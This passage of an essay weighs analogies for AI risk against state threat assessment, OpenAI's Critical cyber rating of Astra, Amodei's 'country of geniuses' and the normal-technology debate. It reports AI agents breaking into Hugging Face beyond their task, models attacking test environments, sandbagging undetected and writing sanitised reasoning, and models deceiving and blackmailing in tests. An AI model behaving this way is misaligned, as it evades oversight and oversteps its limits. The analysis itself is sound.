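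Estimates of capability and intent can also influence each other. Yarhi-Milo found that American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict Soviet forces, then treated the predicted forces as evidence of Soviet intentions. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how wrong such a prediction can be. In 1958 American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about Soviet missile production. By September 1961 satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead.

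Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials misjudged both Saddam Hussein's weapons and his intentions. They believed that he had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme, and they warned that he might pass such weapons to terrorists. He had used chemical weapons before and had obstructed inspectors, so many analysts took his evasiveness as a sign that he was hiding weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. They concluded that he had kept up uncertainty about his weapons partly to deter Iran.

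Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British intelligence agencies judged its intent correctly but overestimated its capability. From late 2021 both governments warned that Russia was planning to invade, though several European governments doubted it. The more than 150,000 troops Russia had massed near the border could have been a bluff, but the Americans also had intelligence about Russia's plans. Yet many officials who foresaw the invasion expected Kyiv to fall within days. They had counted Russia's soldiers and tanks without allowing enough for its poor planning and supply, or for how hard the Ukrainians would fight.

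These cases are famous partly because somebody was badly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments make such mistakes. But they count against the assumption that capability is easy to see and intent is impossible to see.

### The costs of assuming the worst

In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Benjamin Friedman defines threat inflation as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger. It needn't involve lying. If you warn someone on a beginners' ski slope in New Hampshire about avalanches, and tell her about skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies, everything you say may be true, but you have left out how unlikely an avalanche is where she is skiing.

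Many scholars blame such errors on honest misperception, but Friedman puts more weight on interests. If a policy benefits a few organisations a lot and costs everybody else a little, those organisations have good reason to exaggerate the danger, and hardly anyone else has reason to check. Most information about foreign weapons also comes from governments and analysts with ties to them.

AI companies likewise know more about their models than anyone else does, and talk of danger can make a product sound impressive. But a few companies would bear most of the cost of strict safety rules, while the benefits would be spread thinly over everyone. Friedman's theory implies that governments may do very little about a danger when the costs and benefits of acting are divided this way. So his theory gives us reason to distrust the companies' reassurances as well as their warnings.

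Stigler, who teaches at the US Naval War College, uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show how dangerous a precaution can be. Kennedy confronted the Soviet Union over its missiles in Cuba although he put the chance of war at between one in three and even. The United States then tolerated the growth of the Soviet arsenal from 3,322 warheads to about 45,000 in 1986, so Stigler infers that it could probably have tolerated the missiles in Cuba too. He also says the invasion of Iraq, which was supposed to remove a danger, was the main cause of the rise of several terrorist groups.

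A critic can object that this relies on hindsight. Perhaps the later arsenals were tolerable partly because the crisis had frightened both governments into being more careful. They set up their hotline the following year. Governments also underestimate their rivals. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts from the 1960s with the missiles the Soviet Union later built, and found that the forecasts were usually too low. Friedman admits it can be hard to tell exaggeration from a prudent warning, and Stigler says he deliberately argues the sceptical side.

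### Where AI systems differ from states

An AI system, like a rival state, may conceal what it would do. But the weapons a state buys are some evidence of its aims because the state chooses them, whereas an AI system doesn't choose its abilities. Developers train it to write software because customers will pay for that, and they would do so whether the system turned out to be obedient or treacherous.

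In the example of the 100 states, the hostile ones were three times as likely to arm, so arming was evidence of hostility. But if dangerous and harmless AI systems are equally likely to be good at coding, learning that a system is good at coding shouldn't change our estimate of its intent. Our estimate should change if the system went out of its way to gain powers that its task didn't require.

Developers can also rerun tests on copies of a model and retrain it if it behaves badly, but nobody can test how events in 1938 would have gone under a different British prime minister.

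We can work out what such tests are worth by replacing the neighbouring country with an AI system. The system again has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Monitoring it costs 1 and halves the damage, while withdrawing it costs 20 and removes the danger. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones.

- A system that fails the test has a 49 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is high enough to justify withdrawing it.
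- A system that passes has a chance of about 0.6 per cent, which is low enough to stop monitoring it.

Now suppose that dangerous systems often recognise the test, so it catches only 45 per cent of them. A system that passes still has a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the monitoring should continue. Good tests can therefore replace some precautions, but only if the systems can't recognise them.

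Capability changes much faster in AI than it does among states. OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" cyber capability in February 2026, and it rated another model "Critical", the next level up, less than seven months later. That is hardly enough time for a navy to build one ship. Capability can also be hard to see. For example, a model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends partly on the harness. So the usual reasons for watching capability instead of intent are weaker for AI than for states.

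### OpenAI's Critical threshold

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the cyber threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
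- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

Neither condition mentions what the model tends to do. A perfectly obedient model could meet both.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it hadn't yet released. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI therefore began taking precautions while it was still unsure even of Astra's capability.

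Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did well on that too, and in the process it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

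OpenAI uses evidence about propensity when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The company has to guard against malicious users and against a model that takes unauthorised actions by itself. To measure this second tendency, it turned the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, into traps that gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

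That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that Astra always respects limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra was still flagged for serious misbehaviour, though about half as often as Sol. The overview also reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra hides anything without being asked, but it makes a clean test result less reassuring.

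The tests are still changing. According to its system card (2026), OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations by 22 September, less than three weeks after the model's release.

Precaution has drawbacks here too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work is unrelated to security.

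OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September and planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. The Critical rating therefore meant that Astra needed stronger protections, not that OpenAI thought it was hostile or too dangerous to sell. This is a sensible way to use evidence about capability, but OpenAI stood to profit from the release and was also the one that judged the protections sufficient.

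### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares advanced AI to a foreign power in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines that 50 million people appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. Each is far more capable than any Nobel prizewinner or statesman and thinks ten times as fast as we do. He asks how a national security adviser should assess this "country of geniuses".

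The adviser would want to know whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its people, and whether a dictator controlled it. Even a peaceful country might put millions of people elsewhere out of work. Amodei expects that a competent official would call it "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". "Threat" here has the loose sense, because the adviser doesn't yet know what the country wants. Amodei thinks the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and that the key question is how likely it is to choose to.

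He rejects the view that AI, like a robot vacuum cleaner, could not turn on us, since models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. He also rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power, which rests on the claim that power helps with most of the tasks developers train it on. He thinks this treats a vague argument about incentives as a proof. It assumes that a model pursues a single goal with complete consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from. So he denies that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles".

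He is still worried, because training is unpredictable. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that people deserve to die for eating animals. He thinks some of these behaviours will persist, and that some of those will be destructive.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, likes much of Amodei's essay but objects that it plays down the stakes and doesn't engage with the pessimists' actual arguments. He has a point about the arguments. The coffee robot argument works even if the robot has many goals, as long as nothing else it values outweighs stopping people from pressing its off switch. But Amodei's main claim still holds, because that argument doesn't give us a probability for real systems either.

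The comparison with a country works well for capability because it makes us think about what millions of fast, skilled workers could do together. It is less reliable for intent. A country has a government and some common interests, whereas the copies of a model won't necessarily act together. The copies would, though, already be working inside our banks and hospitals. Amodei adds that AI companies use similar training methods, so many systems could go wrong in the same way at once.

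His examples also affect how alarming the country seems. He mentions Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as countries that people feared would dominate the world. An adviser who thought instead of the United States overtaking Britain around 1900 would remember that a rising power doesn't always attack the old one.

Amodei's recommendations fit the calculation about the border, in which a small chance of attack justified fortifying but not striking first. He would begin with laws that make the largest AI companies disclose how they test their models and what problems they find, and he would add stricter rules if the evidence of danger became stronger. This approach depends on the evidence arriving in time. Britain had six years to study Hitler's government before the war, while Amodei thought in January 2026 that his country of geniuses might be only one or two years away.

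## Choosing between rival comparisons

Many comparisons with AI have a rival that supports the opposite conclusion. On a podcast, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra repeated the idea that training an AI system may be like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. Such an animal may be charming while it is small, but it could tear your face off as an adult, however well you raise it. In 2024 Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever.

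Barnett suspected that using a golden retriever instead of a chimpanzee would have undermined her point. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows misalignment is possible, since an animal can seem friendly and still turn on its keeper, but he saw in it no reason to expect an AI system to turn out like a chimpanzee instead of a dog. He made the same complaint about comparing AI training to evolution. Following Pope, he thought that what a person learns in one lifetime was at least as natural a comparison for how training shapes goals.

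Barnett allowed three uses for an analogy: explaining a new idea, giving people a picture of it, and supplying one case in a reference class. He thought the first two were generally bad as arguments, and the third was weak until someone had looked for all the relevant cases, including those that count against the analogy, and worked out the base rate.

This is harder than it sounds, even for animals. The geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large, wild, plant-eating or omnivorous land mammals that people might have domesticated. They domesticated 14 of these, or about 9 per cent. One of Barnett's critics similarly said that tame species are rare exceptions. But livestock now outweigh all wild mammals by more than ten to one, so a large mammal picked at random from those alive today is probably tame.

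Both counts are right, and we can't choose between them without asking how developers make AI systems. Barnett pointed out that nobody has bred chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas training constantly selects AI systems for it. If he is right that selection for good behaviour is the important similarity, wild species are the wrong class to compare AI with. But then the argument depends on how well training works, and no longer on the comparison with animals.

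### Can anyone do without comparisons?

Barnett wanted people to rely mainly on detailed arguments about AI itself. Several readers replied, much as Hanson had to Yudkowsky, that a forecast about systems that don't exist yet has to start from something else.

Readers also found a comparison in Barnett's own forecast. He expected AI systems to be "born directly into our society", shaped by us to fill human roles, and to become friends to hundreds of millions of people. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One reader noticed that it makes AI sound like our children. If the passage had begun by describing AI as an alien intelligence that had read everything people ever wrote about manipulating one another, these friendships would sound sinister.

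Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as a picture, not an argument. That is fair, but the word "straightforward" still obscures his choice of reference class. Anyone who extends current trends assumes that the most capable future systems will resemble today's language models more than, say, a program that learned Go by playing itself. That assumption may be correct.

His advice has become easier to follow since 2024. OpenAI's agents knowingly went outside their task at Hugging Face, so we don't need a comparison with chimpanzees to show that a model can do this. For much more capable systems, people still have to argue from comparisons with other things.

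Another reply to Barnett was that critics should judge the point someone is making, regardless of what they compare AI to. Physics textbooks compare an electromagnetic field to a shaking string, and the fact that a field can't be tied in a knot is no objection to the comparison. Likewise, comparing AI to a chimpanzee is a reasonable way to say that good behaviour in a weak creature doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a strong one. The comparison becomes misleading when a listener also concludes that AI will be ferocious.

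Some readers suggested always pairing an analogy with an opposing one, which can quickly expose a disagreement. The retriever is reassuring because breeders could see how grown dogs behaved around people they were able to bite. So people who disagree about the chimpanzee and the retriever should ask whether developers can see how a system behaves when it has real power. This is much the same as asking how many dangerous goals the developers' tests catch, and both sides can look for evidence about that.

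Pairing an analogy with an opposing one works only if the opposing one is good. On Cotra's podcast, the alternatives to the chimpanzee analogy were a can opener, a toaster and Google Maps. Barnett objected that few well-informed optimists thought of AI that way by 2024.

Barnett also complained that readers of forums where many people worry about AI objected more when he compared AI to domestic animals than when he compared it to aliens, although nobody has ever met an alien. One defence was that calling AI "alien" at least admits our ignorance, while a familiar comparison makes us overconfident. Barnett replied that the word brings to mind a Hollywood invader who shares none of our history or concepts, whereas language models learned their concepts from us. Another defence was that wrongly dismissing the danger could kill everyone, while wrongly fearing it would mainly cause delay. This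 may justify more precautions, but it doesn't improve a bad argument for danger.

### Google Maps, electricity and false alarms

The reassuring comparisons deserve the same scrutiny. Google Maps seems safe because people decided what it should do and wrote code to make it do that. Cotra answered that nobody writes a modern AI system's behaviour this way. A toaster is a poor comparison for an agent for the same reasons a calculator is.

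Electricity is a more serious comparison because it changed nearly every industry, as AI may. We can use it to study how an economy absorbs a new technology. But electric current has no goals, and its source doesn't affect the results of the machines it powers. Two AI models might give a hospital different diagnoses for the same patient, while a scanner gives the same result whichever power station supplies it. Electricity may also be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because electric companies had to run wires to every building, while AI reaches people through an internet they already have.

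People also compare warnings about AI with earlier warnings that did not come true. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade killed far fewer, and the world's population has more than doubled since he wrote. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that now looks weak, because it feared misuse.

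If all you know is that somebody is predicting a disaster, past false alarms are a good reason for doubt. But a list of false alarms leaves out the warnings that were right. In 2004 American officials rehearsed for an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans, and Katrina flooded it the next year. Other warnings failed to come true partly because people acted on them. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of those gases. A list of past predictions also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record that it was correct.

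### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the reassuring side much further in a 2025 essay. They compare AI to electricity and the industrial revolution, and expect it to transform society over decades. At first, factory owners often replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors, about forty years after the first power stations.

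Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, describe a similar path for AI. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Early adopters then use it to make simple apps. Much later, society adapts, perhaps to software made for each user. On this view, a jump in test scores shows progress in the method, and the later stages can still take a long time.

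Narayanan and Kapoor also object to reasoning from "superintelligence" straight to control. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to split intelligence into capability and power, where power is the ability to change the world. A very capable system might have little power if people limited what it could reach and checked its work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

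The gorilla argument leaves out the distinction between capability and power. But a system can have power that people didn't grant it, because some capabilities are also ways of gaining power. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into Hugging Face by being good at breaking into computers.

The essay also argues that a system will have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones. A machine that took orders absurdly literally would fail long before anyone let it run a paper-clip factory. This argument works well against Bostrom's example, but less well for a model that recognises when people are testing it.

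*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the choice of reference class. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI is like past technologies from the claim that "impacts arrive gradually". AI's effects may be gradual at first, but the effects of something unprecedented might be too. The reply is right about the logic. If both sides expect a slow start, slow adoption in the early years is about equally likely under either view (a likelihood ratio near 1), so it can't settle which of them is right.

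In an interview, Narayanan described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks how anyone could call such a technology normal. The example also raises a difficulty for the claim that people will stay in charge, because an executive who can overrule the system but never does may be in charge in little more than name.

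Some of this dispute is about the label "normal technology". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they didn't think it would convey that they were offering an alternative to treating AI as exceptional. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, admired the label as a slogan and predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Barnett's complaint therefore applies here too, since Narayanan and Kapoor chose the word "normal" partly for the picture it gives, although their argument about the slow spread of inventions doesn't depend on it.

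### Three camps with different precedents

The Federation of American Scientists sorts the debate about AI into three camps, which it says disagree partly because they have different past cases in mind.

| Camp | Past cases | Who or what acts | Main worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | AI's earlier booms and busts, cryptocurrencies | People who sell, buy and promote AI | Fraud, wasted investment, systems that don't work |
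| Normal technology | Steam, electricity | People and institutions that use AI | Unreliable systems in important jobs, too much trust in them, dangerous abilities in more hands |
| Autonomous power | Evolution, unfamiliar minds, pandemics | Increasingly, AI systems themselves | Loss of control, concentration of power |

The choice of camp can matter more than anything else in an estimate. Suppose that someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent if the mirage camp is right, 1 per cent if the normal-technology camp is right and 20 per cent if the autonomous-power camp is right. She gives the camps weights of 40, 40 and 20 per cent. (All these figures are invented.) Her overall estimate is

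0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.4 per cent

Nine-tenths of this total comes from the autonomous-power camp. If she raises that camp's weight to 40 per cent and gives the others 30 per cent each, the total becomes 8.3 per cent. Refining her estimate for the mirage camp would hardly change the total.

The Federation believes many policy disagreements follow from people's choice of analogy. People's existing views probably also shape which analogy they choose, since someone who already thinks AI is hype will readily think of cryptocurrencies. Agreeing on a reference class wouldn't end the camps' other disagreements, such as whether to study a model by itself or the organisation that uses it, and whether to act on thought experiments before there is direct evidence.

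Still, the camps make different predictions, so evidence can favour one over another. Evidence has counted against the strongest mirage view, that AI's general abilities are an illusion, as models have learned unfamiliar games and found real flaws in web browsers. A weaker version could still be right that investors will lose money even if the technology works, as many did in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s. The Federation's study, which the Future of Life Institute funded, concentrates mostly on the other two camps.

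It also advises officials to ask what they would do if their favourite view were wrong. Some measures make sense under more than one view. Better tests, for example, would expose both useless and dangerous products, and governments need staff who can tell them apart.

### What nuclear history can teach

Nuclear weapons are among the most popular comparisons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that try to draw lessons from them. These works note that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter to the balance of power and could cause global harm. They also list many differences. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and it is harder to detect than uranium. The world also agrees much less about its dangers than it did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

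Critics often treat the differences between AI and nuclear weapons as a reason to drop the comparison. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without a close likeness, for example by supplying concepts. During the Cold War, each superpower knew that attacking the other would lead to its own destruction. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea to AI, proposing that rival states might deter one another from seizing a decisive lead by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

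Failed attempts to control nuclear technology can be instructive too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, in one account because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. A treaty that froze one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason. Spies got into the Manhattan Project, and Toby Ord draws the lesson that a company may have very little time for safety work if it leaves that work to the last moment and relies on secrecy to keep its rivals behind.

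A failed proposal can still widen the range of ideas people will discuss. Governments seriously considered giving up control of the world's most powerful weapon, so it isn't absurd to discuss international control of the most powerful computers.

These lessons have limits. Controlling the supply of advanced chips is a little like controlling uranium, but chips aren't radioactive, and a stolen model can be used without repeating the training that produced it. We also have only one nuclear history, and people sometimes get it wrong. According to a popular story, the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign for secrecy led German scientists to reject graphite for their reactors and choose heavy water, which held them back. But the historian Mark Walker found in German records that a German scientist had worked out how to make graphite pure enough. The authorities chose heavy water mainly for economic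 reasons.

Nuclear history is very little help in predicting what an AI system would try to do, because all the intentions involved were human. A warhead doesn't choose its target, look for a way around an obstacle or behave differently when an inspector arrives. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has compared an AI takeover to a nuclear war, because everyone would lose. That is a good reason for rival governments to cooperate if a takeover is a real possibility, but the comparison is not evidence that it is one.

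### Adding comparisons together

Suppose that someone gives a claim about AI a 20 per cent chance, which is odds of 0.25. She then hears three comparisons in its favour, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If they are independent, her new odds are

0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2

or 67 per cent. If all three rest on the same similarity, she learns something only once. Her odds are then 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or 33 per cent.

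Comparisons are independent here if, once we know whether the claim is true, the success of one doesn't change how likely the others are to succeed. Real comparisons often overlap in part. If hearing the first reduces the likelihood ratios of the other two to 1.2, the odds are 0.25 × 2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 0.72, a probability of about 42 per cent.

To find overlap between comparisons, a reader can look for a disanalogy and see how many of them it weakens. Gorillas had no say in what humans wanted, the Aztecs had none in what Cortés wanted, and we would have none in what visiting aliens wanted. If developers can shape what AI systems want, all three comparisons become weaker, so they should count for much less than three separate pieces of evidence. The contraception example is more independent of them because it is about how an attempt to shape goals might fail.

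Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two comparisons also requires that both bear on the same claim. The gorilla comparison is evidence about whether an advanced AI could overpower humans, while the coffee robot is evidence about whether it would try to, so multiplying their ratios would be a mistake.

How a speaker found the comparisons can matter even more than whether they overlap. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a slave, a demon and the new electricity. To use invented figures, suppose that each analogy, independently of the others, has a 20 per cent chance of looking alarming if AI is dangerous and a 10 per cent chance if it is safe. If our listener draws three at random and all of them look alarming, each has a likelihood ratio of 2, and she should again raise her probability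 that AI is dangerous from 20 to 67 per cent.

Now suppose a speaker searches the whole list for three alarming analogies. He will find them more than 99 per cent of the time if AI is dangerous, and about 92 per cent of the time if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.08, so she should raise her probability that AI is dangerous from 20 to 21 per cent, even if his three analogies are exactly the ones she would have drawn.

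### Effects on opinion and law

A comparison can influence people even if it is poor evidence. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people how to deal with rising crime in an imaginary city. Those who read that crime was a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement than those who read that it was a "virus". But LawAI notes that most of the virus group still favoured law enforcement, so the metaphor changed some people's recommendations but not the majority view. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran a follow-up with more conditions and found no effect of the metaphor.

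Pranav Khadpe and colleagues tested metaphors for AI itself in 2020. They told people that a chatbot was like, for example, a toddler or a trained professional. Hidden human operators wrote all the replies without knowing which description each person had seen. People rated the chatbot more highly when the metaphor had led them to expect less. This shows that a metaphor can change how people judge the same performance, but the study didn't test whether a talk about gorillas changes anyone's mind about extinction.

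Maas's evidence about policy comes mostly from historical and legal cases. For years the US military described the internet as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and Maas says this helped create US Cyber Command. It is hard to know how much the metaphor contributed, because a serious infection of military networks in 2008 also gave the Pentagon a reason to act.

The influence of a comparison is easier to see in court, where lawyers often argue that an old rule covers a new thing because the two are alike. American law protects online services from liability for much of what their users post. If a chatbot is like a search engine, its maker might have some of this protection when the chatbot produces a false statement about a person, but if it is more like an author, the maker might have none. In a copyright case, artists called image generators collage tools that store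 compressed copies of their work. Defenders compared the software to an inspector who measures a picture in every possible way and keeps no copy.

International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war. Each comparison has different consequences for whether armies may use autonomous weapons. In debates about publishing AI research, one side compares the field to open science and another to computer security, where revealing a flaw has usually helped defenders to fix it. Maas warns that this benefit may not carry over to AI, because nobody can fix people's tendency to believe convincing lies the way a company patches a program.

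He suggests identifying the alternatives to a metaphor and asking what each one leaves out and which institutions would be in charge if people adopted it, rather than trying to find the correct metaphor. Treating AI as a product, for instance, places it under product-safety law, which may do nothing about dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model.
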